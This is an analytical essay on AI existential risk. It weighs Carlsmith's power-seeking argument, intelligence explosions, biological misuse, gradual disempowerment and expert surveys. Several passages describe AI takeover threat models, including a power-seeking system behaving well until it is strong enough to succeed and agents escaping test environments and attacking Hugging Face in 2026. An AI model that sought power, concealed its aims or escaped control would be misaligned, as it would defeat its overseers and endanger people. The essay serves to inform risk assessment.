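A trillion-dollar disaster would fall far short of ending human control. Covid cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, by an estimate Carlsmith cites, and the government survived. People would also fight back, and at first they would control the power stations and chip factories the AI systems depended on. Carlsmith agrees they might well win. But he thinks a world in which AI had already done so much damage would be in serious trouble, since people would have failed to act on the earlier warnings.

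6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. (95%)

Carlsmith loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An optimist could reply that AI systems might create a good future on their own. Another problem is that the definition doesn't measure the welfare of people now alive. People who had permanently lost all power might be miserable, comfortable or dead, so the 95% is not a probability of mass suffering.

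Multiplying the six numbers gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If we set the first two premises to 100%, because companies are plainly trying to build these systems and getting closer, and keep the rest, the product is 9.9%, only about double the original 5%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether the systems will seek power and whether people can stop them, and the evidence from 2026 is much more limited on those questions.

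Some critics think long chains like this give probabilities that are too low. People are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability. A forecaster who gives 80% to every step gets 51% with three steps, 26% with six and 11% with ten, even if all three chains describe the same event. Forecasters may also treat the steps as more independent than they are, because it is hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. And the catastrophe could happen even if a premise fails, for example if somebody builds a dangerous system out of curiosity when there is little money in it.

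*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* also objects to Carlsmith's starting point. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could also ask what has to go right for people to be safe. If avoiding catastrophe requires three things, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance of catastrophe is 49%. The review compares this with a similar concern raised by Nate Soares, another AI risk researcher.

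Carlsmith had listed most of these problems himself. He replied in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that assessing a claim without splitting it into premises can hide how many things it requires. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. This is a weak check because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones.

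A more basic complaint is that the inputs are guesses. Carlsmith calls them unstable and subjective. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Someone who found each premise half as likely as he did would get 0.08%, which is 64 times lower than his estimate. He also admits that the people he talks to most about the subject are mostly worried about it. The chain of premises is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for producing a number.

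### AI that speeds up AI research

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on AI improving suddenly, but a sudden improvement would leave people less time to correct mistakes. Chan and colleagues argue that this could happen through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and make years of progress in months or less. Their paper attracted attention because its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*.

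A leading AI company now employs a few thousand researchers. If an AI system became as good as an expert, the company could run enough copies to do the work of millions. The copies would help build a better system, which would do better research, and so on. But good ideas get harder to find, so the process might slow down.

Economists describe the balance between these two effects with a number, r, which is roughly how many times the quality of the software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the simplest model, the computers stay the same and daily research is proportional to the quality of the software. Progress then keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is 1.5, for example, each doubling of quality takes about 79% as long as the one before, while if r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last.

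Chan and colleagues cite central estimates for r of about 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research, according to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report. They calculate that if AI research became fully automated and r stayed in that range, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

The estimates of r are uncertain enough to include values below 1. For language models, researchers have estimated research effort from the number of published papers, which leaves out ideas that the field borrows from other kinds of AI. Computing power may also limit the pace of progress. Training a large model takes three months or more (Exame, *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos*, 2026), so a year's progress every five weeks would have to come from much shorter training runs or from improvements that don't need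 a new large run.

Chan and colleagues discuss these obstacles and think the feedback loop might overcome some of them. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they consider an explosion far from certain. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos*, they describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect.

People interpret Anthropic's jump from 1% to 26% in the share of research handed over to AI in two ways. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* explains that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the start of a feedback loop, while others see an ordinary tool, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper. The figures are Anthropic's own measurements. A better test would be whether AI abilities improve faster as the share grows, because a company could hand over a quarter of its research and still advance at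 the old pace if the remaining work takes just as long.

Even a real intelligence explosion would not hurt anyone by itself, and it could bring medical cures years earlier. But it would leave people less time to respond, which would strengthen the loss-of-control argument. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

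### Deliberate misuse

AI systems could also cause a catastrophe while doing exactly what someone tells them to. Most of the concern is about biological weapons, because a disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it.

1. Somebody wants to kill people on an enormous scale.

Very few people try to kill with biological weapons, and most terrorists choose guns or bombs. But in the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. It had plenty of money and several trained scientists, yet those attempts failed. Its best-known attack, with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killed 13 people. The cult's lack of skill seems to have limited the deaths more than any lack of intent.

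2. AI gives such people skills that they would otherwise lack.

The best evidence against this premise is a randomised trial from mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience tried a series of tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

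With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, we would expect about ten successes in the AI group, and a difference of ten to five could well be luck. Results for individual tasks, however, slightly favored the AI group. In cell culture, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling the tasks gave an estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence that chatbots had not made virus-building easy for beginners by mid-2025, but it is too weak to show whether they had a smaller effect.

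The trial is also out of date, because its models are more than a year old and companies have since released systems that can work on a problem for much longer. No comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared. Better models might help a lot if beginners fail because they can't work out what went wrong, but not much if they fail because they lack manual skill, which written advice can't easily teach. The trial also doesn't show whether AI helps trained biologists, who already know how to handle cells and may need help with the design.

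AI can help design chemical weapons. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known one. Someone would still have to make the chemicals, which is often harder than finding the formula.

3. The attack does enormous damage before anyone can stop it.

Governments can track outbreaks, companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences, and AI could speed up vaccine design. These defences have gaps, and the attacker's main advantage is that a disease can spread before a vaccine is available. The first Covid vaccines reached the public about a year after the outbreak began, which was very fast by past standards, but millions had already been infected. An attacker could also release several diseases at once.

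Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so AI could make them easier sooner. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents are directly relevant to the second premise here, because the agents got into a real company's systems without detailed human direction. But a cyberattack kills only indirectly, for instance by cutting off electricity to a hospital. NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage, a tenth of LEAP's monetary threshold for a major harm event, and engineers got most of the affected systems working again within weeks. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, but they may not be able to repair them quickly enough, particularly in power stations and water works that run on old equipment.

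### Slow loss of human influence

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher of AI Atoosa Kasirzadeh, argues that AI could cause a catastrophe gradually as well as suddenly. A "decisive" risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, usually a takeover by a superintelligent system. An "accumulative" risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic instability, which weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

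Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed account in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their scenario doesn't require an attack or an AI system that plans to take over. The argument has roughly three premises.

1. Governments and companies treat people as well as they do partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.

One reply is that rich countries already support millions of people they don't need in this sense. Pensioners do little paid work, and governments spend heavily on them. But pensioners vote, and their governments still depend on younger workers, who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has seen what a government would do if it needed hardly anyone. Some oil states offer a partial comparison, because they get their money from oil and can ignore taxpayers. A few of these states treat their citizens generously, and others do not.

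2. AI replaces people in most of these roles, because organisations that keep slower and more expensive humans lose out to rivals.

Laws or people's preferences could keep humans in some jobs. A country may insist on human judges, and many patients would prefer a human nurse. The pressure to replace people with AI is stronger where countries compete, since a government that keeps humans in charge of its air defences could lose a war to one that doesn't.

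3. People fail to reverse the change while they still can.

The argument's weakest point is probably that the process is slow, so people would have time to notice and object. Kulveit and colleagues respond that the economy, culture and the state affect one another. Companies that no longer need workers can still lobby for laws, and AI-made media can influence what voters want. Each step may also bring a benefit, such as cheaper goods or quicker decisions, so it may be hard to say which step people should have refused.

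Gradual disempowerment is hard to test for because its early stages would look like ordinary, successful use of AI. A steady fall in wages' share of national income would be evidence for it, and so would governments raising most of their revenue from a few AI companies. The employment data up to 2026 don't come close to showing such a change. A gap in hiring among young software developers is compatible with the first stage, but also with an ordinary shift between occupations.

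AI could also do damage by making other disasters more likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use Ord's term "risk factor" for something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, or weakens our ability to respond to one, without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could lead countries to develop and use worse weapons. They argue that AI available in 2022 could already be a risk factor, for example by contributing to an arms race between countries or spreading disinformation.

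A small effect on a large risk could matter a great deal. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5% a year, the chance over 50 years would be about 22%. If tension over AI raised the yearly figure to 0.75%, the 50-year figure would be about 31%. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured AI's effect on the real risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their idea as a hypothesis. They also deliberately leave out most of the ways AI could lower the same risks, such as better detection of epidemics, so we can't tell from their paper whether the net effect is harmful.

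### Concentrated power and lost income

People can suffer severely without dying in large numbers. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. *Life and Death During the Great Depression* (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009) found that suicides increased during the Depression but life expectancy in the United States rose. An AI-driven depression could be larger and last longer if three premises hold.

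1. AI makes most people's work worth too little to live on.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread job displacement from AI so far, and earlier machines created new kinds of work as they removed old ones. AI might be different because it could learn the new jobs too. If an AI system can do a new task more cheaply than a person as soon as the task exists, the history of looms and tractors is a poor guide. This would need AI far more reliable than today's, and robots for physical work.

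2. Governments don't replace the income that people lose.

In principle they could afford to. The world economy now produces about $14,000 per person per year, and it would produce more if AI did most of the work. Within one rich country, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income is a familiar kind of policy. Doing this across borders is much harder. If AI put call centres in the Philippines out of business, the profits might go to a company in California, and the Philippine government would struggle to tax them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how multinational companies already avoid tax legally, and how the OECD has responded by trying to agree a global minimum rate.

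3. A small group gains so much power that nobody can make it share.

Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI systems could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials, especially if the systems are loyal to one person. Surveillance could also make resistance harder. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe the spread of face recognition and predictive policing, which let a state learn more about its citizens and give it more power over them.

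Rivalry is the main protection against one AI company dominating the others. Several companies in at least two countries have powerful AI, and none has a large enough lead. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could change this. If one company began making progress ten times as fast three months before its nearest rival did, it would make 30 months of progress at today's pace in that time, while the rival made three. Chan and colleagues also fear that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke an international conflict.

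Of the four routes, this one has the closest historical precedents, since mass unemployment and tyranny have both happened many times. So it is easier to believe that this route could cause severe suffering than that AI could cause extinction. But there is no precedent for harm from which people could never recover. The Great Depression ended, and most dictatorships eventually fall, often because people stop cooperating. If AI made their cooperation unnecessary, a bad regime might last much longer.

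### Slow adoption and resilience

The best-known general case against all these fears is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They think AI will be about as important as electricity or the internet and, like them, will take decades to change the economy. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate steps, and the last is usually the slowest. Factory owners took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. An AI system that passes a law exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's job. In fields such as medicine, where errors can do serious harm, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

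If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have decades to adapt to lost jobs and to discover which systems are unsafe. They also dispute the idea of a superintelligence that humans can't control. In their view, a system's power depends on what it can do in the world, and people can limit that by giving it few permissions, checking its work and keeping ways to stop it. They argue that people would lose control only if organisations handed over important decisions to systems that had not proved trustworthy.

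Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to address misuse through resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks whatever their source. A request for help writing an email usually doesn't reveal whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so a filter at the receiving end may work better than a refusal by the chatbot. They think restricting AI to a few trusted companies could make things worse, because a failure at any one of those companies would then affect everybody.

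The slow-adoption argument is a strong reply to predictions of sudden mass unemployment, and the employment data so far support it. It is a weaker reply to fears of a loss of control inside an AI company, because a company that builds a new system can start using it the same day, while hospitals may take 20 years to adopt it. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, the share of its research that its systems did with light supervision rose from almost none to a quarter within five months. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so slow adoption by the public could not have prevented the attack.

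Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their dispute with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) says both sides agree that AI will remain a normal technology until much more general systems exist. They also agree that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them in the near future, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagree about how soon any of this could happen.

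### How hard extinction would be

Some sceptics accept that AI could become very powerful but doubt that it could kill everyone. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) looked at whether it could do so through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. They asked what each would take to wipe out humans, who live almost everywhere and can adapt.

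They found that causing human extinction would be immensely hard. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, some of them in isolated places. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors too. To cause extinction through climate change, somebody would have to make and release huge quantities of extremely potent greenhouse gases without others stopping them. In any of these cases, an AI system would need to aim at extinction, get control of important physical systems, persuade people to help or hide its plans from them, and keep itself running after the people who maintained it were gone.

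The RAND researchers could not rule out extinction, though. Those who expect extreme harm could also reply that the researchers considered only methods that humans already understand, and that a system much better at science than people might find another. This reply is reasonable up to a point, but it makes the claim of danger almost impossible to test, because one can always imagine an unknown method.

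The study also provides little evidence against smaller disasters, which can still be extreme. The disease that left 800,000 survivors would kill more than eight billion people, but it would not count as extinction under the XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors. A disease that killed a tenth of humanity would be far easier to bring about and would still be the worst event in recorded history. For anyone mainly concerned with human suffering, the deaths of the last 800,000 people would add little to the total.

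### Whether smaller disasters would prompt protection

Many sceptics expect that people would get warnings and act on them. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and count it among the three most popular arguments against existential risk from AI. There are good precedents. Carlsmith mentions that countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents, perhaps too far. Countries have also largely refrained from human cloning. After a frightening AI failure, governments might ban certain systems, even if such bans seem politically impossible now.

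Simple statistics support the idea that a terrible but survivable disaster would probably come before a much worse one and serve as a warning. If deaths per incident follow a heavy-tailed pattern, where the chance that an incident kills at least x people is 1/x, then the first incident to kill at least 100,000 people would have a 90% chance of killing fewer than a million.

The calculation assumes that the incidents are independent and that nobody chooses when they happen. A power-seeking system might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so the first visible failure could be the worst one. Carlsmith raises this possibility and gives other reasons why warnings might not be enough. Safe systems may cost more or do less than risky ones, so careful developers could fall behind unless everyone agrees to be careful. Even if people respond to each accident, they may fix the particular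 fault without solving the underlying problem.

The events of 2026 offer a weak test. Within months of its agents getting out of their test environments, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, which is the kind of reaction sceptics predict. But the most important government refused to join international controls. Donald Trump, the US president, told the United Nations General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Key4biz reports in *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca*. The incidents did little visible harm, though, and an AI failure that killed a few thousand people would put far more pressure on governments.

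The speed of AI progress also matters, because international agreements take years. Countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. If AI research became ten times faster, 23 years of progress at today's pace would take a little over two years.

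## What AI researchers say when surveyed

Most of these arguments depend on premises that nobody can yet check, such as the claim that advanced AI systems will seek power. AI researchers know how the systems work, so they might judge some of the premises better than outsiders. But several premises concern politics, war or epidemics, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of these subjects.

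### The AI Impacts survey

In December 2024 AI Impacts invited researchers who had published the year before at any of five leading conferences or in a leading journal to take a survey. It sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed the answers of 1,580. It published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

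According to Portfolio, the median answer to the general question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The median had doubled from 5% in the 2023 round, while the mean had risen by about an eighth, from 16.2%.

The smaller change is probably the better guide to how far opinion moved. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so the median often jumps from one round number to the next. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% on one version or another of the question. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, that share would have been 49% and the median would have fallen below 10%, with little difference in opinion.

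The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. About 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. Suppose that the 49% who answered below 10% gave 3% on average, and that the 25% in the middle gave 12%. The most worried quarter would then need to average about 53% to produce the overall mean, and would account for three-quarters of it. The mean therefore does not show that researchers generally agree on a roughly one-in-five chance of disaster.

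### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, describes them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The general version has no deadline and doesn't mention a cause. The second asks about the next 100 years, and the third asks only about cases where humans are unable to control advanced AI systems.

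Adding a deadline or a cause can only make the event less likely, so both of the narrower versions should get lower answers. In 2023 the version with the 100-year deadline did, with a mean of 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites this number as the risk of extinction, but the question also covered disempowerment. The version about losing control got a median of 10%, twice that of the general question. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that a disaster is easier to imagine when the question includes a cause. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same effect in the 1980s, when people rated a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

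Wording makes an even bigger difference to answers about timing. The 2024 respondents gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, they gave an even chance that all of them could be automated by 2098. A machine that does every task better can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The survey team doesn't know why the dates are 56 years apart.

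The format of the answer may also matter. Grace discusses an experiment in which people's estimates of extinction risk fell almost a millionfold when researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". She thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem for her survey, because someone who really believed the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. This is a good reply for respondents who already have an estimate in mind, but a person without one may pick any number that sounds small, whether that is 5% or one in a million.

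### Hope and worry in the same answers

The survey also asks respondents to suppose that machines can outperform people at everything, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. In the 2016 round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad, such as human extinction. These add up to 80% because the median for each outcome was calculated separately.

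*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68.3% of respondents to a 2023 survey thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These answers are consistent, since someone can expect a good outcome and still think a 5% chance of an extremely bad one is worth investigating.

A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, cited in Portfolio, found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

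Extinction is also not what most of the researchers worry about. In the 2024 round, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% said so of dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, of authoritarian governments controlling their populations, and of rising inequality. Only 46% said so of powerful AI systems with badly set goals. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, just 3% named existential risk when asked to write in their main concern. Half of them could still give it a 10% chance, because people often worry more about a likely harm than about a worse one they consider improbable.

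### The researchers who did not reply

Nine in ten researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply, and they may think differently from those who did. If 51% of those who replied put the probability at 10% or more, the share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. To narrow that range, we need some idea of why people replied.

Grace's best evidence comes from the 2023 round, which had a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the survey offered payment, so people had reasons to take part other than a fear of extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when they saw the questions about extinction. Grace also found a median of 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.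 This was the same as everyone else's median, so AI safety enthusiasts can't account for the overall result.

But that comparison can't detect sceptics who didn't reply. Suppose that in 2024, researchers who would give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar were twice as likely to reply as those who would give less. That would be a very strong bias, but the 51% among respondents would still correspond to 34% of everyone contacted.

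Some of the differences in response rates that AI Impacts has measured would bias the results in the opposite direction. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and the median risk estimate among those who did respond was higher. Women were 66% as likely to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the people contacted.

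Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The effect on the results is unclear. These researchers see systems that nobody outside the companies has tested, which has alarmed some of them, but people who thought the work was likely to kill everyone would often have declined the job.

The answers were also 21 months old when published, so they predate the escapes of 2026 and most of the rise in AI systems doing AI research. In 2024, 34% of respondents said a slower pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said a faster one and 29% said the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most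 advanced AI. Researchers may well have become more cautious, but different people may have replied, and wanting development to slow isn't quite the same as being most optimistic about a slower pace.

### Objections from inside the field

Several researchers criticised the 2023 round in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He objected that some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which meant almost any answer could support an alarming headline. This is a fair criticism of the question about good and bad outcomes, but it doesn't apply to the general extinction question, which refers only to "future AI advances". A respondent who thinks such machines are impossible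 can answer 0% to that question.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do, or the time frame. Grace partly concedes this in the FAQ, writing that it isn't entirely clear which disasters respondents have in mind and that some of them wrote in outcomes other than extinction.

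Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had. Other critics noted that AI Impacts gets money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has campaigned on extinction risk from AI. Grace replied that there was little incentive to please the funders because money for such surveys had been easy to find, and that much of it went to paying respondents to reduce bias. She added that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

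Dietterich's broader complaint is that few respondents analyze the risk carefully before they answer. Grace doesn't claim that they do. She says the numbers are rough, but that the survey disproves what people used to assert, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey is strong evidence that some do, even if the true figures are well below the reported ones.

### A panel that had to give reasons

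Saeri and colleagues, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, tried to get more considered answers in their Delphi study by having experts read one another's reasoning. They also asked about smaller disasters within five years. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

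In September 2025, the experts divided 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). An expert who put 5 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 35 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic would give catastrophe a 15% chance. The risk's average severity would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5, or 3.25.

They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The experts could revise their ratings in October and again in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

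Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are some of the highest figures:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

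"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or spreading copies of itself, whether the harm comes from misuse or an accident. The experts' average estimate for this category is 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how much the average might have varied if the study had recruited other experts of the same sort. If all such experts are too pessimistic, the true risk could be far below the interval.

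The figures also can't be added up, because the risks may not be independent. A single attack with an AI-designed virus could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and one disaster might lead to another. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would be no higher than that of the most likely risk, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability.

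The researchers warn that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the definitions of the levels could move a risk across the 10% line. They also admit that experts who volunteer may be unusually worried. They invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form. Forecasting panels that set a higher threshold for harm have given much lower probabilities.

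### Why unemployment sits beside weapons

Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). One expert wrote that inequality is deeply entrenched in economic and social systems, and another expected data centres and large models to keep consuming energy.

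The study defined each level of harm separately for ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, but experts gave one set of points for all ten together. An expert could rate a risk as catastrophic because she expected more than a million deaths or because she expected more than $100 billion in losses, so the ratings don't show that experts think unemployment is nearly as likely as a weapon to kill a million people.

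A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of what the world economy produces in a year. If AI cost two million people $10,000 a year each in wages, the total would reach $100 billion in five years. That would be awful for many of them, but most people would not consider it as bad as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year.

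The published averages don't show how much of the 11% for inequality and unemployment, or of the 12% for weapons, refers to deaths. I can only guess, but weapons could obviously reach the top level through mass killing, while unemployment would more likely reach it through lost income. The list is better evidence that experts expect AI to cause major economic damage than that they expect it to be deadly.

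Each expert also picked the three risks that worried them most, this time from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked most often, by 26.8% of the experts. Relying on AI too much or using it unsafely, a category close to some of the chatbot harms that clinicians have recorded, ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity, possibly because experts care about common and visible harms even when these are unlikely to reach the top of the scale.

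### Numbers from individual insiders

The most publicized probabilities come from individuals. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within the next decade. In the same week, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

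*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a range of 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His estimate was for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters that most people survive. He also named no deadline, so his range can't be compared directly with Hubinger's figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

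These statements have some advantages over a survey. Hubinger and Amodei can see systems that most academics can't, and few people like them answered the AI Impacts survey. Hubinger's estimate is also nearly two years newer than the survey's answers.

Quotations from worried researchers in the press don't show how many of their colleagues agree with them. Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, and 26% of them would put the risk at 25% or more, as in the 2024 survey. A journalist could then choose from 2,600 people for an alarming quotation. If the share were only 5%, there would still be 500, and the news coverage might look much the same. A survey at least reports how many people were asked and how many answered.

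People who choose to speak or attend an event can differ greatly from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that audience members at a Harvard event on the subject answered a version of the AI Impacts question before it began. Their average answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers surveyed in 2023. The wording, date and type of respondent all differed, but the most obvious difference is that this audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction.

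Public estimates also influence one another. Hinton may have been reacting to Hubinger's 10% rather than working out his own figure, in which case the two shouldn't count as separate estimates. People at AI companies also have mixed motives. A frightening number can make a company's product sound powerful, but it can also invite regulation or lead to the speaker losing a job. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the team behind another survey of AI researchers complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of views in the field. Some of the people they had in mind were promoting AI rather than warning about it.

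Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to International Business Times. Anthropic and OpenAI could check this cheaply by having an outside group survey all of their executives and technical staff anonymously. The questions would specify a level of harm and a date by which it might occur, and the group would publish the response rate along with the answers.

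## What forecasting panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its LEAP panel about AI roughly monthly since June 2025, and most questions specify a measurable outcome and a date. The panel's median expert thinks AI will probably cause a deadly or very expensive disaster by 2050, but gives only a 2% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by then. The experts also expect rapid AI progress to prevent about a million deaths a year by mid-century, without making people much more satisfied with their lives.

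### Who sits on the panel

The panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had 339 experts in its first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

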